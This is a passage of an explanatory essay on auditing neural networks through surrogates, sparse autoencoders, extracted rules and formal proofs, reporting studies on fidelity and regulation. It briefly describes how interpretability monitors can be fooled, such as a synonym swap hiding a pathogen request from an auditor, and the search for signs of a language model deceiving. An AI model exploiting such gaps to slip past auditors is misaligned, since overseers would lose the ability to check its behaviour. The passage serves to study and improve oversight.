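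The results on code were similar but less uniform. The researchers trained models on Java and simplified one attention head at a time. The simplified models agreed with the originals less often on JavaScript, PHP and Go than on Java, but about as often on more deeply nested Java. When the models had to repeat a name that appeared earlier in the code, simplifying one particular head reduced agreement to 75% on Java and to as little as 61% on the other languages.

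Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) offer a possible explanation in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*. They trained networks to output two facts about a list of 32 yes/no inputs: an easy one, the value of a single input, and a hard one, the parity of four others. The networks learned both perfectly, but the easy fact accounted for far more of the variation in their hidden units. The hard fact was practically invisible in a plot of the two directions with the most variation. A method that keeps only the strongest directions can therefore discard information the network's output depends on, and the loss may not show until the inputs change.

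These experiments used simplified networks rather than if-then rules, and the transformers were small. Later work has found the same problem in larger models. *Geometry-Adaptive Explainer for Faithful Dictionary-Based Interpretability under Distribution Shift* (2026) compared GPT-2 Small and Pythia-1.4B with their sparse autoencoders and transcoders (readable networks that imitate MLP layers). It reports that the mismatch with the original model was smallest for texts from a different period and larger for adversarial texts or texts from a different domain.

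Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, found that replacing one word with a synonym can change a sparse autoencoder's description of a text. They compared the 20 most active features before and after the replacement. The two lists shared roughly 11 features in GPT-2's autoencoder, averaged over the layers, and 17 or 18 in Gemma 2 2B's. In one example, features about growing a pathogen were replaced by features about workplace culture, so an auditor who read only the features would have let a dangerous request pass.

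Part of this instability comes from the models, since GPT-2 itself predicted a different next word for 21% of such replacements. To separate the two causes, Ladner and Althoff calculated a guaranteed limit on how far the sparse autoencoder's output could differ from the values it reconstructs, across a range of altered inputs. Special training lowered this limit by about 90% at one layer of GPT-2. Even then, only two or three of the top 20 features could be proven to stay on the list. Their verification works on one layer at a time and doesn't yet scale to a full model.

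*Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025) trained 270 small models to recognise balanced brackets. Several rules, such as counting the brackets or checking that they nest properly, can fit the same training sequences. The models' attention patterns on familiar sequences usually predicted which rule they would apply to new ones, sometimes even when the rule didn't depend on the attention head that showed the pattern. An internal pattern can therefore be a useful warning sign without being part of the mechanism. But establishing this required training many models and testing them on the new sequences, which an auditor of a single large model can't do.

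### A summary of essay scores

Hemenway and Wolfe (2026), in *Feature-Based Explainability of Transformer Scoring Models*, tried to summarise models of the kind an education authority might want to audit. They trained six transformers to score school essays, one for each combination of three writing tasks and two traits, "Expression" (content and style) and "Conventions" (grammar and mechanics). Each task had about 12,700 essays.

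The researchers described every essay by 61 measurable features, such as average sentence length and variety of vocabulary, and tried to reproduce the transformers' scores from these features. Three of the four surrogate models condensed the features into a few numbers, then added those up with fixed weights. The fourth, a random forest with 100 trees, used the features individually.

| Surrogate | Variance in the scores reproduced |
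|---|---|
| Six groups of features, chosen in advance | 33–57% |
| Three to ten clusters of correlated features | 26–55% |
| Up to eight factors found by statistical analysis | 43–86% |
| Random forest | 81–95% |

(The forest's results are for held-out essays. The other three are for the essays used to fit the surrogates, which gives those surrogates a slight advantage.)

Even the forest makes noticeable errors. Its typical error is 44% of the standard deviation of the scores if it reproduces 81% of the variance, and still 22% if it reproduces 95%. A surrogate that reproduces only 33% has a typical error of 82% of the standard deviation, so its predictions are only a little better than giving every essay the average score.

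The most faithful surrogate, a forest, is too large to read. Its trees can be ten levels deep, so it can have more than 100,000 leaves. Hemenway and Wolfe therefore ranked the features by SHAP values, a standard measure of how much each feature contributes to a prediction. This ranking summarizes the forest, which itself summarizes the transformer. The 81–95% figure applies only to the forest, and nobody could predict an essay's score from the ranking alone.

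The researchers then checked whether the most important features matched the official scoring criteria. For Expression, matching features accounted for 90–95% of the importance of the top 15. For Conventions, they accounted for only 12–18%. An auditor can't tell from this figure whether the Conventions models give grammar little weight, because the 61 features measure grammar crudely, with a limited check for subject-verb agreement. If a transformer penalises errors that the features miss, the forest can reproduce its scores only through other features that tend to accompany those errors. A single researcher also decided which features matched which criteria. Hemenway and Wolfe warn that weak correspondence may reflect the features or the matching.

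The low figure is still a good reason to investigate. An auditor could add grammatical errors to an essay, change nothing else, and see whether the transformer lowers its score.

### Testing whether a model uses a variable

This kind of intervention is necessary because correlated variables can replace each other in a description. Rudin's hypothetical surrogate mentioned race although the model never used it. Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019), in *How do I fool you?*, prove that an explanation can also leave out the variables the model uses, even when its fidelity is perfect. Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues (2019), in *Fairwashing*, show on real data that a reasonably faithful rule list can make a model look much fairer than it is.

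An auditor can use a symbolic summary to choose which variables to test. To test whether the network uses a variable, the auditor changes it while holding the others fixed, which requires only query access. If the output changes, the network uses the variable. If the output never changes in a large sample, any direct use must be rare, although the network might still use something correlated with the variable, such as postcode instead of ethnicity.

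To test a claim about how a model works internally, researchers have to intervene on its internals. Biloš, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models*, did this for three models that predict missing labels in a table from rows with known labels, without any further training. The models are about equally accurate, but the researchers found different short rules for two of them:

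- TabPFNv2: every labelled row votes for its own class, and the attention weights at one late layer determine how much each vote counts.
- TabICLv2: average the internal vectors of the labelled rows in each class, then choose the class whose average is nearest to the new row.

They call such a rule a faithful surrogate if it meets four criteria:

1. Its predicted probabilities correlate with the model's at 0.85 or higher.
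2. Its accuracy is within three percentage points of the model's.
3. Its agreement with the model on classes has a Cohen's kappa of at least 0.8.
4. It survives an intervention that preserves only the components the rule names.

Cohen's kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance, so a rule set can't score well just by always predicting the default class.

The rule for TabPFNv2 met all four criteria on 40 of 49 datasets, and the rule for TabICLv2 met them on 43. A weighted vote was also the best description of the third model, Mitra, but it was 4.5 percentage points less accurate than the model, so it failed the second criterion. The researchers call their thresholds conventional. Moving the first two thresholds by 0.05 changed the counts by only a few datasets.

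The interventions provide evidence that output comparisons cannot. When the researchers gave all rows equal attention at TabPFNv2's voting layer, its accuracy fell from 87% to 49%, no better than always choosing the most common class, so the model depends on those attention weights. This doesn't prove that the vote is all the model does, and Biloš and colleagues acknowledge that later processing may matter when there are many classes. Swapping the rules between models also reduced accuracy, by 33 points when the nearest-average rule was applied to TabPFNv2's internal vectors and by about 40 when the vote was applied to TabICLv2.

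The rules also helped the researchers find weaknesses. If TabPFNv2 works like a weighted vote, wrong labels on the rows that get the most attention should be especially harmful, and their experiments confirmed this. An auditor could use a summary in the same way, to choose tests that a random sample would probably miss.

The description of TabPFNv2 is short partly because it leaves the network to compute the attention weights, which is the hardest step. A reader can understand the vote but can't work out those weights by hand. Like Odense and d'Avila Garcez's rules for the last layer of an image network, the description explains the end of the computation in terms of values from earlier layers.

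### Explaining a closed model with an open one

Auditors often have no access to the internals of a commercial language model. They could instead study an open model that gives similar answers. Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026), in *Surrogate Fidelity*, propose a ladder of tests for whether this is justified:

| Level | What the test compares | Access to the closed model |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction | How strongly each model favours an answer | Output probabilities |
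| Attribution | How this changes when part of the prompt is missing | Output probabilities |
| Mechanistic | How the models' internals respond to the same change | Internals |
| Cross-level | Whether the open model's internals predict the closed model's attributions | Output probabilities |

One study tested 11 models from the Llama, Qwen, GPT and Gemini families. On BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions about short passages, one model's preference for "yes" or "no" typically accounted for 72% of the variation in another's. When the researchers removed one sentence at a time, the change in one model's preference typically accounted for only 45% of the variation in the change in another's. When they removed single words, it was 17%. Two models can therefore agree on the answers but respond quite differently to the evidence.

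Much of the agreement on predictions was just agreement about whether the answer was yes or no. Among questions with the answer "yes" that both models got right, one model's confidence accounted for only 21% of the variation in the other's, compared with 56% for removed sentences. Which test looks stricter therefore depends on the questions in the sample.

Similar internals also did not guarantee similar reasoning. Open models distributed their average attention across the parts of a prompt in almost the same way, with a typical similarity of 90%. But this attention explained less than 1% of the variation in how removing a sentence affected another model's answer. An auditor who saw the matching attention patterns could easily conclude that the models reason alike.

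An auditor can still use an open model to answer some narrower questions. Chlenski and colleagues used Qwen 2.5-14B to predict which sentence of a passage influenced GPT-4o most. On the third of prompts where a single sentence most strongly supported Qwen's answer, the prediction was right 82% of the time, compared with 29% for chance and 63% for choosing the sentence with the most words in common. On the other prompts, it was right only 47% of the time. The auditor can tell the two kinds of prompt apart without access to GPT-4o's internals.

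GPT-4o is now an old model. The researchers had to leave out the Claude and GPT-5 families because users can't get output probabilities from them, so an auditor could not run even the prediction test on those models in its current form.

Extracting rules from the open model adds a second source of error. If the rules agree with the open model on 95% of inputs, and the open model agrees with the closed one on 90% of the same inputs, the rules may agree with the closed model on as few as 85%.

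### Proving things about extracted code

Testing can't rule out rare failures, so some researchers want proofs instead. Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, propose using neural networks to discover how to do a task, but not to carry it out. Their plan works roughly as follows:

1. Train a network on the task.
2. Have an AI system turn what the network has learned into ordinary code, either by writing the code directly or by analysing the network's weights.
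3. Let people specify formally what the code must and must not do.
4. Have an AI system prove that the code meets the specification.
5. Check the proof with a small, trusted program, and build hardware that runs only code with a valid proof.

Checking a proof is easy, even though finding one may be very hard. Tegmark and Omohundro mention a proof checker with only 300 lines of Python. People therefore wouldn't have to trust the AI that wrote the code, or even be able to read the code.

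A proof about extracted rules doesn't automatically apply to the network. Any conclusion about the network is only as strong as the evidence that the two agree. Suppose someone proves that the rules never approve a loan of more than five times the applicant's income. If the rules agree with the network on 99% of applications, the network can break this limit on at most 1% of them, which still allows 10,000 excessive loans in a million decisions.

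There are two ways to close this gap. One is to prove that the rules and the network agree, at least on the inputs that matter, but this can take exponential time. The other, which Tegmark and Omohundro recommend, is to deploy the rules instead of the network. Fidelity then no longer matters for safety, and the rules can differ from the network as long as they meet the specification and do the job well enough.

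Tegmark and Omohundro expect that replacing a network with code extracted from it would lose little performance. They argue that networks are powerful because they are easy to train, and that once a network has found a good algorithm, ordinary code can run it just as efficiently. MIPS, which extracted a two-rule program for binary addition, supports this for simple tasks. The argument is much less clear for language models, which may rely on many partial heuristics. Code extracted from them could be any length, since a computer would check it. But a network's weights and operations are already a kind of program, so extraction helps only if it finds a structure that makes proofs easier. Gross and colleagues' short proofs about tiny transformers lost much of their strength because the weights didn't quite fit the simple explanation.

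Someone also has to write the specification, which is feasible for some important properties, such as that nobody can log in to a computer without valid credentials. But nobody can formally define which photographs show a malignant mole, which is one reason to train a network on examples. A proof could still cover other properties of such a program, but not the correctness of its diagnoses.

Tegmark and Omohundro call their approach the only path to guaranteed control. They point out that computers have finitely many states, so if a safety property has no proof, there must be some way to violate it. This is true in principle, but the shortest proof may be far too long to find, so failing to find one is weak evidence that a system is unsafe.

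Computers have become much better at writing code with proofs. Tegmark (2025), in *Provably Safe AI*, reports success rates of 82% in the programming language Dafny, 44% in Rust and 27% in Lean when people wrote only the specification. These rates don't measure whether AI can extract what a network has learned. Tegmark conjectures that more intelligent networks will be able to express as code a larger share of what they have learned, but gives no experimental evidence.

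A more modest option is to keep the network and check its decisions with verified code. In the loan example, a simple program could block every loan above five times the applicant's income. This would guarantee that the whole system never approves such a loan, without requiring any description of the network. The approach works only for properties that the program can check, so it would not catch the network's unjustified rejections of one employer's staff.

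### Matching the evidence to the question

How much a summary helps depends on what the auditor wants to know:

| Audit question | What a summary can support | Access needed |
|---|---|---|
| How does the model usually behave? | A good approximate answer, if fidelity is high on a random sample of real inputs and within each important group | The model's outputs on that sample |
| Does the model use a certain variable? | A hypothesis to test, whether or not the summary mentions the variable | Outputs for pairs of inputs that differ only in that variable |
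| Is a rare behaviour absent? | An upper limit of about 3/n on its frequency, if the summary lacks the behaviour and agrees with the model on n random inputs | Outputs for a very large sample, or the weights for a proof |
| How will the model behave on new kinds of input? | A prediction to test | Outputs for inputs of the new kind |

The third question matters most in many safety audits, and a summary is least useful there. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) considers a search for signs of deception in a readable stand-in for a language model. If researchers find no signs, they can conclude only that they found none in the stand-in. A positive finding is more useful, because they can then look for the same behaviour in the model itself.

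An auditor with access to the weights can do more than test outputs, but internal evidence has limits too. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) points out that several different circuits can produce the same behaviour, so finding one that does is not enough to show that the model uses it. Biloš and colleagues address this problem by disabling the component being examined.

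### Minimum fidelity as a legal requirement

*Extended Empirical Validation of the Explainability Solution Space* (2026) suggests extracting a decision tree every week for compliance audits and reports to regulators. Regulators would have to compare these trees carefully because, as Bastani and colleagues' repeated extractions showed, a difference between one week's tree and the next may come from the extraction process rather than from a change in the model.

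In 2019, Aïvodji and colleagues criticised European regulations on automated decisions for not defining precisely what counts as a valid explanation, which they saw as a loophole for dishonest companies. Requiring a minimum fidelity would make the definition more precise. To be useful, the requirement would also have to specify where the test inputs come from, who chooses them, and whether the minimum applies separately to small groups. Otherwise, a company could meet a 99% threshold with extracted rules that disagree with the model for everyone in a group that makes up 1% of its customers.

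Limiting the size of an explanation can also limit its accuracy. *The Limits of AI Explainability* (2025) shows that for some models no explanation is both as simple and as accurate as a regulation might require. For example, if a network computes the parity of 20 inputs and all input patterns are equally common, no decision tree with at most 1,000 leaves can reach 90% fidelity.

The paper concludes that a uniform requirement has to be feasible for every model it covers. That doesn't follow if the regulator wants to bar models that lack a short, faithful description from certain decisions, much as Rudin proposes. The law would then restrict which models a company may use, and its burden would depend on how much accuracy the company loses by switching to a model that can meet the requirement.
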